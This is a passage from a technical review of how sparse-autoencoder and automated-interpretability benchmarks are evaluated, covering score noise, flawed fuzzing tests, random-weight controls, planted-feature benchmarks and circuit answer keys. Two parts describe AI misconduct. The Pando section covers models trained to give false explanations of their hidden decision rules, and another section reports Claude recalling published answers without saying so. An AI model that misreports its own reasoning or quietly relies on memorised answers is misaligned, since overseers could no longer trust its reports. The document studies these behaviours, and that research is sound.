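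These calculations weaken the case for exhaustive interpretation as people usually describe it. Labelling and scoring every feature once removes the error from sampling features, but each score is as noisy as before. A safety researcher who sorted a fully labelled dictionary by detection score and read the top ten features would mostly be reading features that scored high by chance. In a larger dictionary, more features can reach the top this way.

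Running the test 14 times would raise the cost of Chen and colleagues' method for the whole Llama 3.2 1B dictionary from $12,321 to about $172,000, and running it 40 times would raise it to about $493,000. These figures are probably too high, because their tests use more text and so may need fewer repetitions. Researchers could also save money by keeping the same explanation and repeating only the scoring, since the results for feature 2208 suggest that much of the noise comes from the test passages. They would spend even less if they scored every feature once and repeated the test only for the features that someone intends to use.

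The noise matters less for benchmarks that report only averages, but a benchmark that publishes feature-level scores or uses them to select features has the same problem as exhaustive labelling.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the evaluation with different draws before interpreting any score, and treat the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.50. The ICCs of their own four scores are all below 0.50 on both models. The rule makes sense for individual features but is too strict for comparing dictionaries, because an average can be precise even when the ICC is low. The spread of the averages over repeated runs is a more relevant check for comparing dictionaries.

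### When the order survives

A change in procedure can alter every score in a study without changing its main conclusion. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, instead of SAE features. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to zero. They asked whether the remaining weights are easier to explain than those of ordinary, dense models.

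The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed 100 short Python functions to describe those places. To test a function, the researchers restored the weight only where the function applied, and then only where it did not. A weight counted as interpretable if restoring it where the function applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the function applied to no more than half of the text.

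They applied three standards of evidence. The most lenient tested each function on the text the language model had used to write it. A stricter one used new text from the same source. The strictest used ten new samples and counted a weight only if its average score was high enough and clearly distinguishable from noise.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
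| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Some decline is to be expected, because choosing the best of 100 functions on one text favours functions that happen to fit that text. The order of the four models is the same in every column. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also repeated their main results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o instead of Gemini 3 Flash as the labelling model, and report that the order stayed the same in all their robustness checks.

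The size of the difference is much less stable than the order. On the original text, the sparse code model has about three times as many interpretable weights as Pythia-70M. Under the strictest standard, it has nearly 40 times as many, but this ratio is very uncertain because Pythia's rate is so low. There is therefore good evidence that these sparse models are more interpretable than the dense ones, but the percentage of a model's weights that counts as interpretable depends heavily on the test.

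## Control tests that should score badly

A score can agree with human ratings and stay steady over repeated tests, yet still be high for the wrong reason. Researchers check for this with *controls*, in which they remove whatever is supposed to produce a high score and see whether the score falls. An autointerp score meant to show that an explanation fits a feature should fall when the scorer receives another feature's explanation. A score meant to show that a dictionary captures what a model has learned should fall when the model has learned nothing, or when the dictionary's features are random. Several common scores fall much less than they should under these controls.

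### Passing the test without the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured how well an *explanation-free rule* can do, a rule that uses only how researchers put a test passage together and ignores the explanation and the text. The data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features, explanations and past test results. It held 1,001 sets of fuzzing results for 500 randomly chosen features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. Nearly all of these results came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

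In fuzzing, the scorer has to tell right markings from wrong ones. Each feature has 20 active passages and five inactive ones. Neuronpedia's software cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so the most active token, such as "simmer" for the heating-verb feature, is normally the ninth. The software marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's peak activity, which nearly always includes the ninth. In inactive passages, it marks tokens at random but resets the random-number generator to the same starting value each time, so the marks land in the same places in all of a feature's inactive passages, and almost never on the ninth token.

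Someone can pass the test without knowing anything about the feature by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. This rule reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations averaged 0.838. A rule based only on the number of marks reaches 0.969, because inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

Neuronpedia did not save the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the version of the software that was probably in use. If that guess is wrong, the marks in inactive passages could have been elsewhere. If 3.6 marks were placed at random among 17 tokens, about one inactive passage in five would have its ninth token marked. The rule's balanced accuracy would then be 0.880, which is not reliably better than 0.838. The counting rule does not depend on where the marks are, so it is better evidence that the test is flawed.

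The language models probably made little use of the marks, since a scorer that relied on them would have scored much higher than 0.838. Chen also examined the few passages where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, using another 50 features and three scorers. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of the 11 active passages with no mark on the ninth token, and rejected all five inactive passages that had one. The scorers may still have used the count, because each was tested on only 16 such passages and they did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did well.

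The average of 0.838 may therefore come mostly from reading the explanations, but we can't tell from the number alone. Chen proposes a stricter standard, under which a score counts as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that doesn't use the explanation on the same passages, and falls to that rule's level or lower when the wrong explanation is swapped in.

EleutherAI's software no longer centres the passages by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive passages. A rule that rejects any passage with a mark there scores 0.978. Chen also found that the explainer had already received ten of the 50 test passages for each feature. Scoring every feature in the dictionary would not have revealed either problem.

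### Finding the passage but not the token

Simulation has a related weakness. Its test sets usually mix passages where the feature is strongly active with random ones, so a scorer can earn a good correlation by recognising the active passages, even if it has no idea which tokens in them matter. Chen separates the two skills with a standard identity:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

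Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' average predicted activity and their average true activity. The square of η is the share of the variation in true activity that lies between passages, and η̂ is defined the same way for the predictions. If the predictions are constant within each passage, η̂ is 1, so the first term vanishes and the score is at most η.

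For 400 neurons in OpenAI's 2023 release, η averages 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations average 0.160. A predictor given each passage's exact average activity, but no information about its tokens, would therefore beat GPT-4. Some of that information is available without any activity data, because the release lists each neuron's five most active passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for the rest scores 0.227. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so the result is a criticism of the test, not of GPT-4.

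To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token stretches of web text at random offsets, so that the active token could be anywhere. Each of the 49 features had about five stretches with activity and five random ones. Always guessing the best fixed position now scored only 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers, scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Most of the 0.331 came from the within-passage term (0.285). Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These drops mean that both models must have used the explanations.

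This repair applies only to simulation. For fuzzing, Chen suggests giving each inactive passage the marks from a randomly chosen active passage. A rule that used only the marks would then have an expected score of at most 0.5, but Chen has not built this test.

The flaws may affect the level of the scores more than the ranking of the features. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred passages and 0.331 on the natural ones, and scored lower on the natural ones for 44 of the 49 features. The two sets also differ in passage length and in the proportion of active passages, so the cropping may not explain the whole drop. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test that Chen had planned in advance did not show that cropping changes the order. However, when Chen tried that test on artificial scores, it detected distortion only once cropping had a weight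 of about 0.6 in the mix, so it could have missed a moderate distortion.

Training a scorer on flawed passages is riskier. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict where features are active, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained with blank explanations scored 0.438, so most of the task could be done without explanations. On natural passages, the model trained with explanations scored 0.193. A team that trains its own scorer to save money could easily end up with one that has mostly learned how the test was built.

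### Always answering "no"

The sequences given to the scorer in SAEBench's autointerp test are unmarked, so it can't exploit marks. But Karvonen and colleagues draw ten of the 14 sequences at random, so a scorer that always answers "no" is right about 71% of the time.

This makes the average of 0.839 that Chanin measured for one of Google's SAEs less impressive than it looks. The share of the possible improvement over always answering "no" is

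(0.839 − 0.714) / (1 − 0.714) = 0.44

The same average can also come from very different scorers. An accuracy of 0.839 means about 2.25 wrong answers out of 14. If all of them are on active sequences, the scorer recognises only 44% of the active sequences, and its balanced accuracy is 0.72. If all of them are on inactive sequences, it recognises every active one, and its balanced accuracy is 0.89. Someone using the explanations to find text that activates a feature would much prefer the second scorer.

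The baseline has less effect on comparisons between dictionaries, because it is about the same for each. Chanin's smaller SAE, with an average of 0.820, still comes second. But the gap looks larger as a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, since this SAE achieves 37% and the top one achieves 44%.

The 0.71 figure is not exact for every feature. A feature active on one token in 1,000 could be active in up to 12% of random 128-token sequences. If the benchmark counts those sequences as active, always answering "no" scores about 0.63. A dictionary with many such features would have a lower baseline than one with mostly rare features, so a small difference in accuracy between the two could partly reflect how often their features are active. Reporting balanced accuracy would remove most of this problem.

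### Explanations made wrong on purpose

Balanced accuracy also misses some flaws in explanations. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics for scoring explanations by checking whether the score falls when they make a correct explanation worse. They did this by changing the labels that record which inputs fit the explanation. In the *missing labels test*, they randomly remove about half of the positive labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the *extra labels test*, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and in idealised examples.

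The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

| Metric | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Share of the most active inputs that fit the explanation | 99% | 0% |
| Correlation on a mix of top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% |

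Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation on all inputs, the F1 score and three others. The main cause of failure is that most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 10 of 10,000 passages, and an explanation that is too broad fits those 10 and 10 others. The scorer correctly rejects 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive passages, so balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. The F1 score ignores correct rejections:

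F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + all errors)

It falls from 1 to 20/30, or 0.67.

Adding more active passages to the test does not help balanced accuracy here, because the errors occur on inactive passages and the test still contains few of the ones that would reveal them. SAEBench has the same problem. It can show that "the word stop" is too broad an explanation only if one of the ten random sequences contains "stop". If "stop" is one token in 10,000, there is about a 12% chance of that. An explanation that is too narrow is much easier to catch, because it makes the scorer reject some of the four active sequences.

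Tests on newly written text tend to have the opposite bias, according to Oikarinen and colleagues. One such test is the clarity score in PIE, the pipeline that explains only the features relevant to one behaviour. If the explanation of the heating-verb feature is "verbs for heating food in recipes", a language model will write recipes for the passages that fit, and the feature will be active on all of them. The passages that do not fit are unlikely to include laboratory protocols, where the feature is also active, so the explanation would score well even though it misses half of what the feature does. PIE's other two scores use real sentences, which is a good reason to report all three.

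Adding random labels only crudely imitates a bad explanation, since real mistakes usually follow some pattern. When Oikarinen and colleagues instead used real broader categories, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to dogs, the results were almost the same. They describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric.

### Models that have learned nothing

Even a correct explanation may not be evidence that the model learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights were random. They used the Pythia family of open models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

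- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers that have the same average and spread as the trained weights;
- the same, but keeping the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the start;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

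Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained version overlapped with those for the three versions with random weights, while the version that received noise scored close to chance. Samples of 100 features are too small to detect modest differences between two SAEs, but a similar pattern appeared across many layers and several model sizes. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model, where random weights gave relatively low scores. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, in which autointerp scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

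The low score for noise also suggests that Llama did not rely mainly on cues in the marks when scoring by fuzzing. Heap and colleagues based their evaluation on EleutherAI's software, and the noise version went through the same marking procedure as the others, so it should have scored well too if Llama had relied mainly on those cues.

Random weights can produce interpretable features because they do not destroy the structure of the text. If a token's vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

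Wx = Σᵢ zᵢ (W dᵢ)

which is again a sum of a few directions with the same amounts zᵢ. Real networks also have steps that are not simple multiplications, but in small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps preserved this structure and may even have strengthened it. An SAE for a random model can therefore still find a feature that is active on the token "simmer", and "the word simmer" would be a correct explanation of it.

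The high scores may be correct. If the question is whether the explanation describes when the feature is active, a feature for one word should score high, whether or not the model has been trained. It is a mistake, though, to treat the score as evidence of what the model learned. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture much more in trained models than in random ones, and that the average scores don't show this.

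Trained and random models did differ on another measure, the entropy of a feature's activity, which records how widely that activity is spread over different tokens. The entropy is −Σₜ qₜ ln qₜ, where qₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token type t. It is 0 for a feature that responds to only one token type and higher for one that responds to many. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as it should if later features are more abstract. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. But high entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, since the version that received noise had the highest entropy.

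The result may also be specific to ordinary language, where many meaningful things correspond to particular words. A chess concept such as a fork has no single token, and Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

Interpreting every feature would not solve this problem. Someone who read every feature of an SAE for a random model would find many clear features for single words and could easily conclude that the model had learned them. The random model has to be part of the comparison, and a benchmark can include it by adding only one more sample.

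### Random features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random. They trained three restricted versions alongside the normal SAE:

- *Frozen decoder:* the features' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- *Frozen encoder:* the weights that determine when each feature is active stay random, and the SAE learns only its thresholds and directions.
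- *Soft-frozen decoder:* the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table shows results for one SAE design at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active per token. For each restricted version, it shows results with the kind of random start that Korznikov and colleagues chose for their main experiments.

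| Version | Reconstruction (share of variance) | Sparse probing, one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

For autointerp, GPT-4o mini explained 200 features per SAE and classified 100 passages for each feature, which was active on half of them. Always answering "no" would score 0.50. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88.

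No single restricted version comes close to fully trained SAEs on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that these versions "match" them is too strong. The frozen decoder does best of the three on sparse probing but poorly on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. In the paper's significance tests, which cover three model layers and two SAE designs with three training runs each, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. But the differences are often small, and a benchmark that gives largely random features 90% of the score of learned ones leaves little room to measure progress.

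The autointerp result is also weaker than it first appears. An autointerp score depends on when a feature is active, and the SAE can still learn that in both frozen-decoder versions. The proper control for autointerp is the frozen encoder, which did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still more than one might expect from random weights, but the drop suggests that the test does respond to learning.

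The soft-frozen decoder also leaves considerable room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being within a cosine of 0.8 of any given meaningful direction. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a close match. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for only 0.31, sparse probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681. These losses are small, so the freedom to move does not explain most of the performance.

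Dictionary size is a more likely explanation for the sparse probing scores. The test picks the best feature for each concept from more than 70,000 candidates, and some will track the concept by chance. RAVEL also selects its features by training on examples. At the study's other two layers, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on RAVEL, so the test could hardly distinguish good features from bad ones there.

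One objection is that SAEs may represent a concept with a group of features, so tests of single features underrate what they learn. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the restricted versions remain competitive when the sparse-probing classifier uses five features instead of one. But for the SAE in the table, the fully trained version's lead over the best restricted one grows from 0.029 with one feature to 0.052 with five. This is some evidence for the objection, though the lead is still modest.

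Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training all three restricted versions with any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each metric separately. Each version took about 12 hours to train on one data-centre graphics card. At the 2.35 cents per feature calculated for PIE, explaining and testing 1,000 features from each of the three would cost about $70. Labelling a whole dictionary would cost far more and would not provide this comparison.

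## Tests where the right answer is known

Controls can reveal that a benchmark scores a bad dictionary too highly, but not whether it ranks the better of two reasonable dictionaries first. To check the ranking, researchers must already know which dictionary is better, and nobody knows the true features of a real language model. They therefore build artificial models with features they put there themselves, called *planted features*. They train SAEs on these models, measure how well each SAE recovers the planted features, and check whether a benchmark ranks the SAEs in the same order.

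### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do this without a language model. A program generates lists of 768 numbers that stand in for the activity of a layer:

a = Σᵢ cᵢ dᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of planted feature i, cᵢ is how active it is in the sample, and b is a fixed offset. An SAE approximates activity as this kind of sum, so its central assumption holds for this data by design. With 16,384 planted features, the directions have to overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, and 34 features are active in each sample.

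The model also has some of the properties that make real features hard to find. The most common features are active hundreds of times as often as the rarest, and some features tend to be active together. In addition, 10,880 features are arranged in 128 trees, the way "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" falls under "animal". A child feature can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together.

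Each SAE has 4,096 features, a quarter of the number planted, because an SAE for a real model probably also has fewer features than the model itself. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

Two scores measure recovery. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures whether the SAE found the right directions. A matching procedure pairs each SAE feature with a different planted feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, and the MCC is their average similarity:

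MCC = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

where wⱼ is the direction of the SAE feature in a pair and dᵢ that of the planted one. The F1 score here measures whether each SAE feature is active at the right times, compared with the planted feature it most resembles. The two can disagree. If a planted feature is active in 100 samples, and an SAE feature with exactly the right direction is active in those 100 and 50 others, the pair adds a perfect 1 to the MCC but has an F1 score of only 0.8.

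Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed activity relatively poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, reconstructed activity best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the planted directions overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed activity even better and recovered the features even worse, so they seem to exploit accidental overlaps. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap with their own planted features, where three of four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

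No SAE came close to perfect recovery, but classifiers trained with the right answers reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Both these classifiers and ordinary SAE features compare a weighted sum with a threshold, so most of the gap probably comes from how SAEs learn rather than from what they can represent.

### Do the benchmarks rank dictionaries correctly?

Chanin used the same artificial model to check three of SAEBench's tests. He trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven sparsity levels each, and added a perfect dictionary for comparison. Its features are the 4,096 most common planted features, with exactly the right activations.

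The artificial model has no text, so the tests needed new tasks. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether planted feature 1,347 is active, rather than whether a biography describes a nurse. Some tasks combine two or three planted features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to one feature for the capital and another for the lower-case letter. Others use planted features that are probably too rare for an SAE of this size to have learned, so scores on those tasks should not depend on how good the dictionary is.

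The table shows the Spearman correlation between each test's scores and the two measures of recovery across the 35 trained SAEs. All the tasks in the table use planted features that the SAEs should have learned.

| Test | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one SAE feature, single planted features | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 SAE features, single planted features | 0.49 | −0.22 |
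| Sparse probing, 16 SAE features, combinations | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 features switched off | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 switched off | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 switched off | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 switched off | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin counts a test as successful if it tracks either the MCC or F1, a generous standard that sparse probing meets. Sparse probing tracks the MCC more closely than it tracks F1 because its classifier can set its own threshold, so an SAE feature's score drops only slightly if the feature is active too often. On planted features that the SAEs had probably not learned, sparse probing's correlations with the MCC were mostly weak or negative, as they should be.

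However, sparse probing cannot separate good dictionaries from very good ones here. When probes used 16 SAE features to detect a single planted feature, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This ceiling may matter less on real models, where scores are much lower. In Chanin's repeated runs on a real SAE, for example, accuracy with five features was 0.85.

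Targeted probe perturbation did much worse. At its standard setting of ten features, its scores had no correlation with the MCC and a strong negative correlation with F1. With only 35 SAEs, the true correlation with the MCC could be as high as about 0.3, but that would be too weak for choosing between dictionaries. The scores also tracked the MCC better on planted features that the SAEs had probably not learned (0.42) than on those they had. Chanin suspects that the test responds to the way SAEs mix features together.

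Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable at its standard setting, with a correlation of 0.65, but it ranks the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the perfect dictionary needs only one or two features for the unwanted concept, while the standard setting switches off ten in every dictionary. The other eight or nine may carry information the classifier needs. In a worse dictionary, all ten may carry traces of the unwanted concept. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative when the test switches off 500 features.

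These results depend partly on the artificial model. Chanin tried three variants of it. The correlation between spurious correlation removal and the MCC was 0.30 when features were active half as often, −0.10 when they were active 1.5 times as often, and 0.90 when their strength varied more. These figures are very uncertain because each variant had only five trained SAEs and one draw of tasks. Targeted probe perturbation did better on the variants, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.77, so its complete failure at the standard setting may be specific to the original model. But those correlations also include the perfect dictionary and three deliberately broken ones, which are easier to rank and make up four of the nine dictionaries in each variant.

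This comparison could not include autointerp, which requires text for a language model to explain, or RAVEL, which requires a model that can answer questions about cities. Planted features of this kind therefore can't be used to check autointerp, the test that comes closest to replacing a human reader.

Chanin did a cruder check of autointerp and RAVEL by damaging a real SAE for Gemma 2 2B in known ways. When he shuffled the features' directions, the autointerp score stayed at 0.790, as expected, because it depends only on when features are active. When he replaced the SAE with random weights but kept the same average number of active features, the score fell to 0.694, about what a scorer would get by always answering "no". The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to about 0.29 in both cases. These results show that both tests can detect an SAE that is broken in a way they measure, but they are little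 evidence that the tests can rank two working SAEs.

### Pando: models with a hidden rule

Researchers can also train a model to follow a known decision rule and check whether an interpretability tool helps someone discover it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no by following such rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car from ten facts about it, such as its colour and horsepower. The others concern choosing a film and violating a safety policy. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the ten facts. For example, a rule that uses two facts might be to buy red cars with more than 200 horsepower and blue cars with less than 150.

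A tool that looks inside the model is unnecessary if the model will simply explain its rule when someone asks. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained some models to give a true explanation with each answer, some to give no explanation, and some to give a false one based on facts that the rule does not use. They also prove a limit on how much a tool can improve the best achievable accuracy:

improvement ≤ √(I / 2)

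The quantity I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer, beyond the examples and the explanation. If a true explanation leaves little to learn, I is close to zero and even an excellent tool will look useless.

For each model, Zhong and colleagues pick ten inputs at random and record the model's answers. Every tool may examine the model only on those ten inputs. GPT-5.1 reads the answers and the tool's output and writes a rule, which GPT-4.1 applies to 90 other inputs to predict the model's answers. The table shows how often the predictions were right. *Gradients* measure how much the model's preference for "yes" would change if its representation of each fact changed slightly, and *relevance patching* is a more refined method of the same kind. The *logit lens* translates activity in the middle of the model into the words the model would produce if processing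 stopped there.

| What GPT-5.1 receives besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features with their labels | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

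Asking the model works better than any tool when it explains itself truthfully. When it doesn't, relevance patching and gradients help by a few percentage points, while SAE features and the logit lens make no clear difference. A circuit-tracing method did no better.

For models with false explanations, relevance patching had almost the same accuracy as a simple program that never looks inside the model. The program, which Zhong and colleagues also tested, searches for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and combines their votes. It was right 78.5% of the time, though it has the advantage of considering only decision trees, which is the correct form of the rule. Relevance patching was clearly better at identifying which facts the rule uses. Without explanations, relevance patching's F1 score was 78%, compared with 68% for the program, 63% for SAE features and 62% for GPT-5.1 with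 no tool.

A further analysis suggests why the other tools failed. In the car scenario, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores across facts, but at most about 2% of the variation in scores based on SAE features. The SAEs were made for Gemma in general, and Zhong and colleagues did not retrain them on the altered models, so the SAEs may have had no features for the new rules. If so, even reading every feature would not have revealed the rule.

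The advantage also depends on the budget. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led GPT-5.1 with no tool by about ten points for models without true explanations. The gap narrowed with more examples because the answers alone revealed more of the rule. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same for budgets of three to 50 examples. The fixed budget therefore seems adequate for comparing tools, but not for stating how much a tool helps in general.

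### Published analyses as an answer key

For real models, the closest thing to a known answer is a published analysis by human experts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used six such analyses to evaluate an automated researcher. Each describes a *circuit*, a set of model components that together perform a task, such as completing the sentence about Arthur and Ruby with the right name. Most of the components are *attention heads*, which move information from one token to another. Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on each component and described its role. GPT-5 then judged which published description best matched Claude's.

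The automated researcher agreed with the experts fairly often, and so did a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results to interpret. But this agreement is informative only to the extent that the experts' published answers are correct. In one analysis of Pythia-160M, experts described a head as attending to the previous token. Claude's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may still do what the experts described on the sentences they studied, but marking Claude wrong for disagreeing would be hard to defend.

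A language model may also recall the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for completing names, it listed many of the heads and their roles from memory. It never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task. For another circuit, it guessed a mechanism similar to the published one without recalling the findings or running any experiments. Published labels for SAE features carry the same risks when researchers use them as an answer key.

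To see whether Claude was relying on memory, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence. It fell very little at lower values, which could mean that Claude filled the gaps from memory or that the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

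Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They separately swap the weights that determine where each head looks and those that determine what it copies, then average the two effects to get a distance between the heads. If an analysis sorts heads into groups by function, heads in the same group should be close together. For each head, the *silhouette score* is

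s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other heads in its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means a clear grouping, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

Across five tasks, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.21 for the experts' groups, from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groups, and from −0.13 to 0.07 for the automated researcher's groups. So the test can distinguish expert analyses from random ones, but even the experts' groups score far below 1. This may be because heads with the same function in different layers work on differently encoded information, in which case swapping them would do damage even if the grouping were right. On four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher tended to agree better with the experts'. However, the test never uses the written descriptions,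 so an analysis that sorted every head correctly but described every group wrongly would still get a good score.

### From artificial models to real ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failures on an artificial model are more likely than successes to carry over to real models. If an SAE can't find features when every feature is a single direction, it is unlikely to do better in a language model, where some features may not be single directions. A success is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how much they overlap, and real models may be difficult in ways the designers did not think of. Sparse probing's good result is therefore a reason to prefer it to the other two tests, but it doesn't prove that sparse probing ranks real dictionaries correctly.

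Several results on the artificial model match those on real ones. In both, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their features despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests, and SAEs detect concepts less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. These matches are encouraging, but researchers already knew the patterns, so the matches are weaker evidence than a correct new prediction would be.

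Failure on artificial tasks is weaker evidence against a benchmark than against an SAE, since the benchmark might fail only because those tasks differ from real ones. For targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, however, Chanin also found that scores in real models could fall as SAEs trained for longer. The case against these two tests is strong because the artificial and real results agree.

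Pando's models are real language models, but training them to follow a rule may have damaged them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the conversation quality of 80 of these models had fallen to 86% of the original Gemma's. The models scored 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models on the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and much of the damage disappeared.

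The change also affected how easy the models were to interpret. The logit lens tended to improve more at revealing a model's rule when the model's general knowledge and conversation had improved more. Changes in these quality measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that improvement. In a separate collection of 19 models with planted habits, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

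These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues highlight the link for only one of the nine tools they tested on Pando's models, so they don't explain away the SAE features' failure. But the logit lens may have failed in Pando partly because the models were in poor condition. A tool's failure on an artificial model is strong evidence against it only if that model is no harder to interpret than a real one. Researchers can check this by using several training methods to plant the same rule and testing whether the tool fails each time.

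## Whether high scores predict usefulness

A dictionary can recover many of a model's features and still be no help with a practical task. People who train SAEs hope to use them to detect harmful requests, change a model's behaviour or find faults in a dataset. If dictionaries with higher scores do these jobs better, researchers can choose a dictionary by its score. Otherwise, they have to test each dictionary on each job, which can take far more work.

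### The case of Matryoshka SAEs

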